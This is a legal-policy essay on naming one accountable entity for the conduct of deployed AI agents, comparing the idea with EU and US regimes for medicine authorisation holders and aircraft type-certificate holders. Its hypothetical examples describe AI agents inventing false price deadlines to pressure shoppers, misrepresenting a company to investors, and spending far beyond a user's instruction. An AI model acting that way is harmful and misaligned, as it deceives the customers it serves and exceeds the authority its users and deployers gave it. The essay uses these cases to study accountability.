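# Naming one accountable entity for the conduct of deployed AI agents

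## Why someone must be named to answer for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A system that reads a customer's complaint, decides it is justified and pays the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the shop's refund policy is not. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives a similar example in a 2026 guide to American law on agents, and says the difference is the capacity "to transact, to access systems, to bind a user to a deal". Software that can do those things can also do them unlawfully, and someone then has to work out which person or company should answer for it.

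Several parties could usually be named to answer for an AI agent. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and the user is the person who gives it a task. All three are legal persons, but the agent is not. A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights, owe duties and be sued.

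In a hypothetical example, a model maker trains a general-purpose language model. A second company, the agent builder, pays for access to the model and uses it to build a shopping agent, adding its own instructions and a connection to a payment system. (Both companies count as developers.) A retailer, the deployer, puts the agent on its website, links it to the stock list and sets the largest discount it may offer. A customer, the user, asks it to find and buy a winter coat for under £100. The agent then starts telling customers that today's price ends at midnight, which is false. Consumer law in many countries forbids invented deadlines, and a shop assistant who made one up would get the shop into trouble. But nobody told the agent to invent one. The model maker trained the model on text that included a lot of sales patter, the agent builder wrote an instruction about closing sales quickly,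 and the retailer set a target and read few of the conversations.

The false deadline is a rule breach, meaning conduct that would break a legal rule if a person did it, whether or not anyone suffers harm. The definition is conditional because the law addresses its rules to persons, so an agent cannot, strictly speaking, break one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls agents "de facto subjects of law" for this reason. Kolt describes a founder who sends out three unsupervised agents to research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The first may violate websites' terms of service while collecting data, the second may infringe intellectual property, and the third may misrepresent the company's prospects. Legislators have begun to use the same conditional wording in statutes. Kolt points to laws in California and New York on the most advanced models, which refer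 to conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

### Compensation, punishment and regulation

People who ask who is responsible for the false deadlines may want to know any of three things, and the answers need not match.

They may want to know who compensates the customer. That is civil liability, the duty to compensate someone harmed, and courts settle it when the injured person sues. But a customer who bought a £90 coat in a hurry, and might have bought it anyway, will not sue.

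People who ask who must answer for an AI agent may want to know who committed a crime. For most serious offences, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, and so looks for a person who intended the outcome or knew it would happen. An American executive order of June 2026, summarised by Baker McKenzie, directs the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. A retailer that neglected its chat logs is very different from a defendant who deliberately used an agent to hack.

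Or they may want to know who must answer to a regulator for the breach and prevent the next one. The consumer authority needs to know which company to write to, and which company must hand over the logs, find the cause and take corrective action, meaning a change, restriction, suspension or withdrawal that stops the breach from recurring. Naming an accountable entity is supposed to settle this last question. An accountable entity is the one legal person named in advance to answer to a regulator for an agent's conduct. In the example, the retailer might owe the customer a few pounds, there may be no criminal, and the only company able to rewrite the offending instruction might be the agent builder, whose product is running in two hundred other shops.

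Civil liability alone may not be enough to prevent harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), argues roughly that the risk of a lawsuit pushes companies to take care. That is plausible where the harm is large and falls on someone who can prove it. It is much less plausible where thousands of people each lose a little, or where a breach has not hurt anyone yet. A court that awards damages also does not normally check six months later whether the product has changed.

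### Why a regulator cannot simply sanction the agent

The usual tools of regulation do not work on the agent itself. An agent owns nothing, so a fine would really target whoever pays on its behalf. Suspending its licence would fail because the retailer could copy the software and run an identical agent under a new name the same day. An order to change its behaviour would be addressed to the only member of the chain with no control over the agent's training, instructions or permissions.

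Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that American law treats AI as property, with no rights or duties and so no liability of its own. Idaho and Utah have also passed statutes that forbid granting it personhood. Mukherjee and Chang show how hard it can be even to say what "the agent" is. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches many subordinate agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the subordinates or the agent that launched them. The user gave an innocent and very general instruction, and the developer can point to the tool's many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the agent's independence therefore shields the people around it. They want courts to examine how the agent was built to pursue goals, predict consequences and avoid harm, and then to trace fault back to particular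 humans. This may well help a judge after the event, but a regulator could not use it to find out whom to contact while the event is under way.

Could the law make the agent a person instead? It has done so for companies, after all. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the body that advises on law reform, raised the idea in a discussion paper of July 2025. As Legal Futures reported in *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission called the option "perhaps radical" but thought that it might become more salient as systems advance. It also observed that the law would then need some mechanism for sanctioning an AI system that committed an offence. This is where the comparison with companies gives trouble. A company has owners who lose money when it pays a fine and managers who can lose their jobs, and even so, as Mukherjee and Chang note, scholars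 still argue about whether fines deter companies. An agent with a bank balance would have neither owners nor managers unless the law supplied them, at which point it might as well have gone to them directly. (Companies run by AI, where the legal person is real but may have no human in charge, are a harder case.)

The law has also long made one person answer for the dealings of another whom it does not recognise as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang cite Roman slaves, who had no legal personhood but traded with funds their masters gave them. A creditor could sue the master for the full debt if the master had ordered the deal, and otherwise for up to the value of the fund. The precedent is ugly, but it shows that legal systems can attach responsibility to whoever sets an actor to work and profits from it, without first deciding what the actor is.

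### "The AI did it"

Courts and legislatures have so far given little weight to the defence that a machine was at fault. The best-known case is a small dispute over an airfare refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer was that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on another page of the same website, they could not. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely.

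Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's interpretation, although later accounts attribute it to the airline. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

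The decision is sound but narrow. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and the chatbot only answered questions. Air Canada was the only company before the tribunal, and it gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so Rivers had no occasion to ask whether an outside developer had built it or should share the blame. Rivers also ordered Air Canada only to pay money. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt in February 2023 that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. It was not Rivers's job to check whether the company did so, and the decision doesn't indicate that anyone else was responsible for checking.

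California has written the same idea into law. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office announced the signing of her Assembly Bill 316 in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*. Under what is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with that argument. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text addresses this by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable, and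 on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

That last phrase matters when several companies are involved. Suppose the shopping agent spends £900 of the customer's money instead of £90, and the customer sues in California. The model maker and the agent builder developed AI, and the retailer used it. None of them can blame the agent, but each can still blame the other two, and the customer must still prove every element of the claim. The bill therefore falls slightly short of Krell's claim to the committee that it "ensures that there is a legal entity held to account", because all three companies may escape liability if nobody could have foreseen what happened. The section also has no effect on a breach that injures no plaintiff, such as a false deadline that fooled no one.

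Other American law also leaves open who must answer for an agent. Since 2000 the federal E-SIGN Act has let "electronic agents" form binding contracts, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and Baker McKenzie notes that courts must decide when it is. In an early dispute over computer access, an online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that had shopped through customers' accounts. The marketplace chose whom to hold responsible, after the event and for its own reasons. It won an injunction, which is now on hold pending appeal.

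English lawyers have reached a similar position by argument. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, concluded that existing legal principles are generally adequate. Its starting point, as the law firm Freshfields describes it, is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law must divide responsibility among persons who can be. A business cannot escape liability for a false statement just because its chatbot produced it, but developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms that they could not foresee, according to the news report *AI liability clarified?*. The taskforce's statements are not law, though judges have adopted earlier ones, and this one covers only compensation under private law for non-deliberate harms. A year earlier, the Law Commission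 had raised a broader concern about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm an AI system causes or for its "other conduct", as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. Other conduct includes rule breaches that harm nobody, which the law of damages does not address.

### The British principle of 2022

For a short time, British policy seemed to require a named entity to answer for AI. In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport proposed six principles for regulators to apply to AI. Under one of them, accountability for what AI produces and legal liability "must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person", whether a company or a human being. The Law Society of Ireland reported the proposal under the headline *British AI plans require named 'legal person'* (2022).

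The headline was slightly overstated. An *identified* person is one whom everyone can name before anything goes wrong, but an *identifiable* person may be one whom a court picks out after three years of litigation. In that weaker sense, *Moffatt* meets the standard without any new policy. The department also asked regulators to consider guidance and voluntary measures first. Its only example of responsibility moving to a new party was self-driving vehicles, a field in which Parliament later passed a law providing for a designated company.

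In a white paper of March 2023, the UK government replaced the principle with "accountability and governance", which calls for "clear lines of accountability" across the life of an AI system. The government listed this among its improvements, but the new principle only expects everyone who designs, trains, deploys or otherwise uses AI to take appropriate measures. It does not place a duty on any particular party. The government accepted that legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify and reduce the risks, but it would not say who that was. It argued that too much liability for businesses that merely use AI could put them off adopting it, and that too much for the makers of general-purpose models would hamper innovation. Both worries are reasonable, but together they apply to most of the parties who could be held liable. The government concluded that it was "too soon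 to make decisions about liability", and it gave the principles no statutory force.

Little has changed since. In February 2026, Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* that at least 13 British regulators had some remit over AI, but none was dedicated to it. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said large developers can far too easily pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm. In the shopping chain, a retailer would sign a standard contract that makes it answerable for a model it cannot inspect. The committee asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A government spokesperson acknowledged that month that the existing framework may not always suffice,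 according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By 2 December, ministers had decided to seek international agreement first, through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Five tests for a scheme that names someone

Turning the principle into a working scheme requires answering at least five questions. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, vehicles and financial markets have had to answer the same five, so we can use them to compare what those regulators did.

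1. *Whom does the scheme name, and how?* The legal act that names the accountable entity is its designation, usually an entry in a register or an approval. A scheme might designate the agent builder, who can repair the agent, or the retailer, who can see what it does each day.
2. *What starts a duty?* It could be an injury, a complaint, or the bare fact of a breach. Much depends on attribution, which means treating the agent's act as grounds for action against the accountable entity. If attribution requires proof that the entity was careless, the arguments about foreseeability return.
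3. *What must the entity monitor, report and correct?* A retailer that never reads its agent's conversations will have no false deadlines to report. A duty to correct is worth little if the entity has no contractual or technical means of changing the agent.
4. *What sanction follows?* A fine may be a tolerable cost of business for a large company. Losing permission to run the agent at all is harder to absorb, and it hits every customer who relies on the agent, including those it has served perfectly well.
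5. *What happens if the entity disappears?* Companies go bankrupt, sell product lines and move abroad, while copies of their software carry on running. If the agent builder folds, the retailer may find itself with an agent that it can switch off but cannot repair.

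## Medicines: the company that holds the marketing authorisation

Nobody may sell a medicine in the European Union without a marketing authorisation, a permit that a national regulator or the European Commission grants after reviewing evidence of the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. Each authorisation has a holder, the general name for the accountable entity in an approval-based scheme. The holder, nearly always a company, answers to regulators for the medicine's safety as long as the medicine is on sale.

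EU law makes the holder of a marketing authorisation responsible for marketing the medicine, even if the holder does not make, sell or prescribe it. For example, a company in Dublin might hold the authorisations for a gout tablet in Spain, Germany and Poland, while a factory near Hyderabad makes the tablets, a distributor in Madrid supplies Spanish pharmacies, and thousands of doctors decide who takes them. If the tablets turned out to damage people's livers, regulators would write to the Dublin company. The holder remains responsible even if it appoints a representative. It must be established in the EU, so that regulators can reach it, and must print its name and address on the box.

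Most of the holder's safety duties are in Title IX of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which covers pharmacovigilance, the work of detecting, assessing and preventing the harmful effects of medicines. Regulation 726/2004 applies much the same duties to medicines that the Commission authorises for the whole Union. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the national regulators, adds practical detail in its guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices.

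On 3 December 2026, the EU published a new regulation and a new directive to replace both laws. They enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions will not apply until December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. Until then, holders work under the older rules. The Commission's 2023 draft of the new directive kept separate articles on the holder's pharmacovigilance system and on risk management (EUmonitor, *Artikelen bij COM(2023)192*, 2023), so the Commission was not trying to move these duties to anyone else.

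### The qualified person and the master file

The directive requires a holder to have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance "permanently and continuously at his disposal". This person lives and works in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the system that monitors the medicine's safety. The holder gives the person's name and contact details to the regulators. Under EMA's guidelines, the person must have enough authority in the company to influence how the system works, and regulators must be able to reach them at any hour.

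The qualified person is an example of a nominated individual, a human being inside the accountable entity who has a personal duty under the scheme. The company remains answerable too, because the directive requires member states to provide for penalties on the authorisation holder. It cannot avoid them by blaming the doctor it appointed.

The holder must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes where reports arrive, who assesses them, which contractors and databases are involved and how the holder checks the work. If a regulator asks for a copy, the holder must provide it within seven days. The directive also requires the holder to audit its system regularly and put a note of the main findings in the file. The holder may remove the note only after fully carrying out the corrective actions, so an inspector can see from the file which of the main problems the company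 has found but not finished fixing.

### Fifteen days or ninety

On Monday 3 March 2025, a pharmacist in Seville tells a sales representative from the Madrid distributor that a customer who has been taking the gout tablets is in hospital with acute hepatitis. The customer is 58 and was also taking an antifungal, so the pharmacist isn't sure that the tablets are to blame.

Under EMA's guidelines, a valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporting period starts when anyone working for the holder, including a contractor, learns of all four. So 3 March counts as day zero even if the representative forgets to tell Dublin for a week.

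A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or causes a birth defect. The holder must report a serious reaction to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, within 15 days, here by 18 March. If the customer had only felt sick, the reaction would not have been serious and the holder would have had 90 days, until 1 June. The 15-day limit covers serious reactions anywhere in the world, while the 90-day limit covers only reactions in the EU. The usual limit in aviation is much shorter, at 72 hours.

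The holder must record every suspected reaction that comes to its attention, even if nobody has proved that the tablets caused the hepatitis or that anyone was careless. It must also consider any report from a patient or a health professional. The monitoring system covers reactions to uses outside the terms of the authorisation, so the company could not use a doctor's prescription for the wrong illness as a reason to ignore the case. The holder must then follow the case up. If a biopsy result arrives on 7 April and changes the assessment of the case, the guidelines give the holder another 15 days, until 22 April, to update the report.

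The pharmacist could instead have told the Spanish regulator, which would have had the same 15 days to enter the report in EudraVigilance, where the holder could read it. Regulators therefore do not rely on the holder alone for news of its product. This second channel may go unused, however. The directive requires member states to encourage patients and professionals to report, but each state decides whether to oblige doctors and pharmacists to do so.

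### From a single case to a new warning

The holder can learn very little from one sick patient, so it has to look for signals, meaning information that suggests a new risk or a change in a known one. In June its staff find four more liver cases among patients in Germany and Poland, all of whom were taking the same antifungal. On 16 June the holder informs EMA and the national regulators, which also screen the same database and might have found the signal first. EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which decides how urgently to pursue each signal, considers this one in July and asks the holder to cover it in its next periodic safety report.

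In a periodic safety report, the holder summarises the data on a medicine's benefits and risks, gives its own scientific evaluation of the balance between them, and supplies sales figures with an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. The estimate is needed to judge the level of risk, because five liver cases among two million patients would suggest a much lower risk than five among two thousand. The authorisation sets how often reports are due. For older medicines without a fixed schedule, the default is every six months during the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that.

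The gout tablet is new, and its authorisations require six-monthly reports. The next report covers data up to 30 June. Under EMA's guidelines, the holder has 70 days to submit it, until 8 September. An assessor from one member state then has 60 days to evaluate it, until 7 November. The holder and the other states have 30 days to comment, until 7 December, and the assessor has 15 more days to revise the evaluation, until 22 December. The committee adopts a recommendation at its January meeting, and the national regulators have another 30 days to agree on what to do. If everyone uses the time allowed, the regulators agree on a new warning in February 2026, nearly a year after the pharmacist spoke to the representative.

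In the meantime, the holder must keep a risk management plan that describes the medicine's known and suspected risks and how the holder will study and reduce them. The plan for the gout tablet might add a study of liver injury and a blood test before treatment. The holder must then monitor whether such measures work. If German doctors skip the blood test, the holder's measure has failed, even though the holder sent them all a letter.

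### Changing the label, restricting use and withdrawing the medicine

EU law makes the holder responsible for keeping the medicine's leaflet and prescribing information in line with current science. The holder normally applies to the regulators for a change, called a variation, and waits for approval. In an emergency it can impose an urgent safety restriction first.

Suppose a patient in Kraków dies of liver failure on 2 December 2025. The next day the holder tells the regulators that it is ruling out use with the antifungal. If no regulator objects within 24 hours, the restriction counts as accepted, and the holder has until 18 December to file the formal application. The holder also writes to doctors. This step takes about a day, whereas the periodic report takes months, so the speed of the response depends heavily on whether the holder chooses to act.

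Regulators can also act without the company. After two more deaths, Spain suspends its authorisation for the tablets on 12 January 2026 and bans their use on its territory. The directive requires Spain to give its reasons to EMA, the Commission and the other member states by the next working day. EMA checks whether the concern affects similar medicines from other companies. If it does, the procedure covers those medicines too. The committee has 60 days, until 14 March, to recommend anything from no action to revoking the authorisations. The national regulators then have 30 days, until 13 April, to agree on a position. If they cannot agree, the Commission takes over.

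If the holder stops selling the tablets in Spain on safety grounds, it must tell the regulators, who must then open the same urgent procedure. This makes it much harder for a company to quietly withdraw a dangerous medicine in one country while still selling it in another.

### Reactions that nobody reports

The invented case depended on a pharmacist who mentioned a sick customer to a sales representative, but most reactions are never reported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) found 37 studies, from 12 countries, that measured under-reporting. Researchers in such studies search intensively for reactions, for example by checking the records of every patient on a ward, and then count how many reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported to it.

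Some evidence suggests that serious reactions go unreported slightly less often. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% went unreported. In five hospital studies of more serious reactions in general, the median was 95%.

These figures mean that the number of reports is a very poor guide to how often a reaction happens. They do not mean that regulators miss 94% of dangerous medicines, because a signal may need only a handful of good reports, and five were enough for the gout tablet. The studies also used a wide variety of methods, and the review is now twenty years old. However, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still called under-reporting a major limitation of voluntary reporting. They were updating a 2009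 review that had found under-reporting strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. A holder's deadline starts only when someone reports a reaction, so it can meet every deadline and still learn of almost no reactions.

### The Roche case

The Swiss company Roche did not assess what people had told it. Roche keeps all its EU-wide authorisations in one subsidiary, Roche Registration Ltd, then based in Welwyn Garden City, north of London. In early 2012 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, carried out a routine inspection of Roche's British headquarters. It made three findings that it classed as critical, according to the High Court in *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (2014).

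EMA published the main figures that June in *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting*. Roche had some 80,000 reports from the United States that nobody had checked for suspected adverse reactions, including 15,161 reports of deaths. The inspection also found problems with Roche's evaluation and reporting of about 23,000 suspected reactions from its ordinary reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

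The 80,000 reports came from a patient support programme that helped people with insurance claims and the delivery of their medicines. Its staff recorded every death among participants, whatever the cause, because a death affected the insurance and the next shipment. The death figure may therefore include many patients who died of the illness they were being treated for. Roche later gave a lower total for the reports, which the regulators still had to verify. EMA had no evidence at the time that patients had come to harm, but nobody could rule it out because nobody had assessed the reports.

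Genentech, an American company in the Roche group, owned the programme, called Access Solutions, and ran it with contractors such as McKesson. The MHRA concluded that Genentech and McKesson had received reports of adverse events and failed to pass them on, and that this put Roche itself in breach. This is a strict form of attribution, since the holder was responsible for what call handlers at another company, on another continent, had heard while dealing with insurance. In 2013 Genentech discovered about 1.2 million further records that might contain safety data, and Roche wrote to EMA about them.

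At the Commission's request, EMA opened a penalty procedure against Roche on 23 October 2012, covering 19 medicines (*European Medicines Agency starts infringement procedure to investigate Roche's alleged non-compliance*, 2012). The Commission can fine a holder that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties up to 5% of its EU turnover in the preceding business year. European Biotechnology put Roche's maximum possible fine at US$685m (*Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*).

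Such a fine comes only after a long procedure. EMA first investigates, and must give the holder at least four weeks to answer each formal request for documents. A holder that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a separate fine of up to 0.5% of turnover. EMA then reports to the Commission, which decides whether to issue a statement of objections, the formal list of accusations. The holder may reply in writing and ask for a hearing, and can challenge any fine in the EU's courts, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2015).

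This was the first case under these rules, and it went slowly. EMA had no inspectors of its own, so it borrowed an official from the MHRA. EMA finished its report in April 2014, but in July 2015 the Commission asked for more investigation. EMA's update *Infringement procedure against Roche* records that the second report followed in July 2016. By then EMA had assessed the additional data and found no important new safety concerns, and it left the terms of all the authorisations unchanged.

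The Commission closed the case in December 2017 without imposing a penalty or issuing a statement of objections, as it announced in *Pharma investigations*. Roche had accepted all the findings, fixed the problems and promised to keep improving, which satisfied the Commission. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), welcomed the decision as a sign that the rules exist to raise compliance rather than produce fines. The medical journal Prescrire, in *Drug companies' impunity from EU authorities* (2019), called the verdict "extremely conciliatory".

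The Commission could probably have fined Roche, at least if it could show negligence, but it chose not to. Prescrire blamed the law, but overstated the test when it said a fine is allowed only if a breach has substantial consequences for public health and the company refuses to cooperate. The rules, as the High Court quoted them, also cover breaches that *may* have significant implications for public health, or that have effects in more than one member state. Cooperation is only one of the factors the Commission weighs. A company that reads the case today might conclude that the best way to handle a large backlog is to wait for an inspection, then apologise and clear it.

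The case also shows the limits of asking a holder to report on itself. Roche's system reported some reactions, but the company had not treated its insurance helpline as a source of safety data, so it had not read the helpline's records for reactions to report. An outside inspection exposed the gap. Self-reporting worked rather better once inspectors were involved, and Genentech itself found the 1.2 million extra records.

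Regulators face a trade-off between punishing holders and getting candid answers from them. Roche went to court because the MHRA had passed material from a follow-up inspection to EMA during the penalty procedure. It argued that the inspectors should have warned it, so that it could have taken legal advice and used its right to silence. Its qualified person, Peter De Veene, told the High Court that holders tend to accept inspectors' findings without question and concentrate on fixing the problems. Roche lost its appeal in 2015, when the Court of Appeal pointed out that it would have full rights of defence before anyone could fine it. That seems fair, but holders will probably be less frank with inspectors if they expect every answer to be used in a penalty case.

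### A label the company cannot change

American law imposes broadly similar duties. Under section 314.80 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company whose application the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved must report within 15 calendar days any reaction that is serious and unexpected, meaning absent from the current label. The EU's limit covers all serious reactions, expected or not. Other American reports go into periodic summaries, quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the reaction, which removes one reason not to report. Section 314.81 also requires the company to file an annual report and to report a contaminated or mislabelled batch within three working days. American law has no equivalent of the EU's qualified person.

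Two US Supreme Court decisions show why it matters whether the named company can correct its product. Both concern civil liability, but the point about control also applies to duties to a regulator.

Diana Levine, the plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), was a Vermont musician who went to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by the IV-push method, and the drug entered an artery. Levine developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene from injection into an artery but did not rule out IV push, although at least 20 earlier injections of the drug had ended in amputation. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable under state law for a label the FDA had approved.

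The court ruled against Wyeth by six votes to three. FDA rules allowed the company to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards, much as an EU holder can with an urgent safety restriction. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Wyeth could have avoided liability only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

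Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had a similar complaint and lost. Their doctors prescribed Reglan, a brand of the stomach drug metoclopramide, and their pharmacists supplied generic versions. After years of treatment, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often permanent movement disorder. They sued the generic manufacturers over inadequate warnings. But a generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug, and the FDA did not let generic makers strengthen a warning on their own. They could only ask the agency to change the label for everyone. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court held five to four that the manufacturers could not be liable under state law for failing to strengthen their warnings, because federal law forbade them to do so.

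The outcome depended on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the difference from *Wyeth* "makes little sense" from the women's point of view. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would have restored the link between responsibility and control, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

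The generic makers still had to collect and report adverse reactions, so the FDA had a company to write to. But that company lacked the power to fix the problem by itself, as a retailer would if only the agent builder could rewrite its AI agent's instructions. A regulator can either give the named company the power to make the correction or name whoever already has it. The EU's urgent safety restriction is an example of the first approach, and the holder of a generic's authorisation can use it too.

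### When the holder changes or gives up

Companies often buy and sell medicines, and the authorisation can pass to the buyer. A 1996 regulation sets out the procedure for medicines that the Commission authorises. The current holder applies to EMA, and the new one shows that it can take over all the duties, which includes naming its own qualified person. EMA and the two companies agree on a handover date, and the medicine has a holder throughout. EMA can object only if the paperwork is incomplete or the new holder is not established in the EU, so it does not test whether the buyer has the money or staff to run the system well for the next ten years.

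A holder can also give a medicine up. It must normally tell regulators at least two months before it stops supplying the medicine, and give its reasons. If the medicine stays off the market for three years in a row, the authorisation generally lapses. Nobody else takes on the holder's duties by default. In its 2023 proposals for the new legislation, the Commission wanted a holder giving up a critical medicine to first offer the authorisation on reasonable terms to a company willing to keep selling the medicine.

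Some harms appear only after a medicine's authorisation has ended. A patient who took the gout tablets in 2025 might develop cirrhosis in 2029, long after the authorisations had ended. The holder's reporting duties continue while an authorisation is suspended. But once the holder has withdrawn it or a regulator has revoked it, EMA's guidelines only encourage the former holder to keep collecting reports.

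## Aircraft: the company that holds the type certificate

An airliner can stay in service for decades after the factory stops building it, whereas patients use up the last packs of a discontinued medicine within a few years. Aviation regulators therefore want the company that holds the type certificate, a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design, to answer for that design for as long as anyone flies the aircraft.

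A type certificate covers a design, so if an airline buys forty aircraft of one model, a single type certificate applies to all forty. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU.

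The American rules are in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* of the eCFR, an online version of the federal regulations. An applicant submits drawings, test reports and calculations, and certifies that the design meets every applicable requirement. An aircraft with a new type of turbine engine needs at least 300 hours of test flights. The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall in another way, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

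Even a careful approval depends on predictions. Engineers estimate how quickly metal will fatigue and how often a pump will fail, and they assume that mechanics will follow the manual and pilots will follow their training. EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, which sets out certificate holders' general duties and official guidance on them, acknowledges that experience may prove some of these assumptions wrong. A design fault will be in every aircraft built to that design, and the certificate holder has the drawings and calculations needed to correct it. An unsafe condition can exist even if the aircraft complies with every requirement, so a regulator can demand a correction without first proving that the holder broke a rule or was careless.

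### Reports within 24 or 72 hours

American holders must report thirteen kinds of occurrence, including engine failures, fires caused by a faulty system, brake failures caused by structural damage, and flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. A holder must also report a defect that could cause such an occurrence if the defective product has left its factory. The report is due within 24 hours, or the following Monday if the deadline falls on a weekend.

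In the EU the limit is 72 hours, but the duty is wider. EASA requires the holder to report anything it knows of that has made the aircraft unsafe or might do so, not only events on a list. The holder must have a system for collecting and analysing reports, including those of near misses, and must tell airlines how to submit them. If an engine bursts and damages the aircraft's main structure, the holder should contact EASA at once by the fastest means available and send the full written report within 72 hours.

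Both limits are shorter than those for medicines, but they start later. A drug company's limit starts when any of its contractors hears of a suspected reaction. In aviation, the American limit starts when the holder *determines* that a reportable failure has occurred, and the European one when it *identifies* a possible unsafe condition. An engineering department could spend six weeks deciding whether a fault is dangerous and still report on time. The later start is reasonable because a large fleet produces a great many minor faults, and the regulator could not use a report on each of them. But it leaves the decision about whether a fault is serious enough to report to the company with the most to lose from it.

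Holders also have duties when nothing has gone wrong. Under American rules, a holder that applied for its certificate after January 1981 must give each aircraft's owner a full set of maintenance instructions and make later changes available to everyone who has to follow them. In the EU, EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* requires the holder for a large aeroplane to keep its programme for preventing dangerous cracks and corrosion valid throughout the aeroplane's working life. It also requires every holder to keep meeting the eligibility conditions for a certificate and to carry out the reporting and correction duties.

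### How an airworthiness directive works

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to inspect, change or restrict aircraft of a particular design. EASA must issue one when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others. The directive identifies the danger, the aircraft affected, the action required and the deadline.

Suppose a mechanic in Porto finds a cracked flap bracket on a Lisbon airline's turboprop on 2 March 2026. A company in Hamburg holds the type certificate, and the mechanic's employer reports the crack to that company. Its engineers compare the crack with their original calculations, and on 9 March they conclude that the bracket could break in flight. They have until 12 March to tell EASA. If they report on the last day, EASA's guidance gives them until 11 April to explain what they found, what they propose to do, and why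 the rest of the fleet can safely keep flying in the meantime.

EASA decides that the other turboprops probably have the same weakness. The holder proposes an inspection within 100 flights and a stronger bracket within a year, and EASA approves the plan. The holder must then send the instructions to every operator it knows of. These rules require the holder to supply a design and instructions, but not free brackets.

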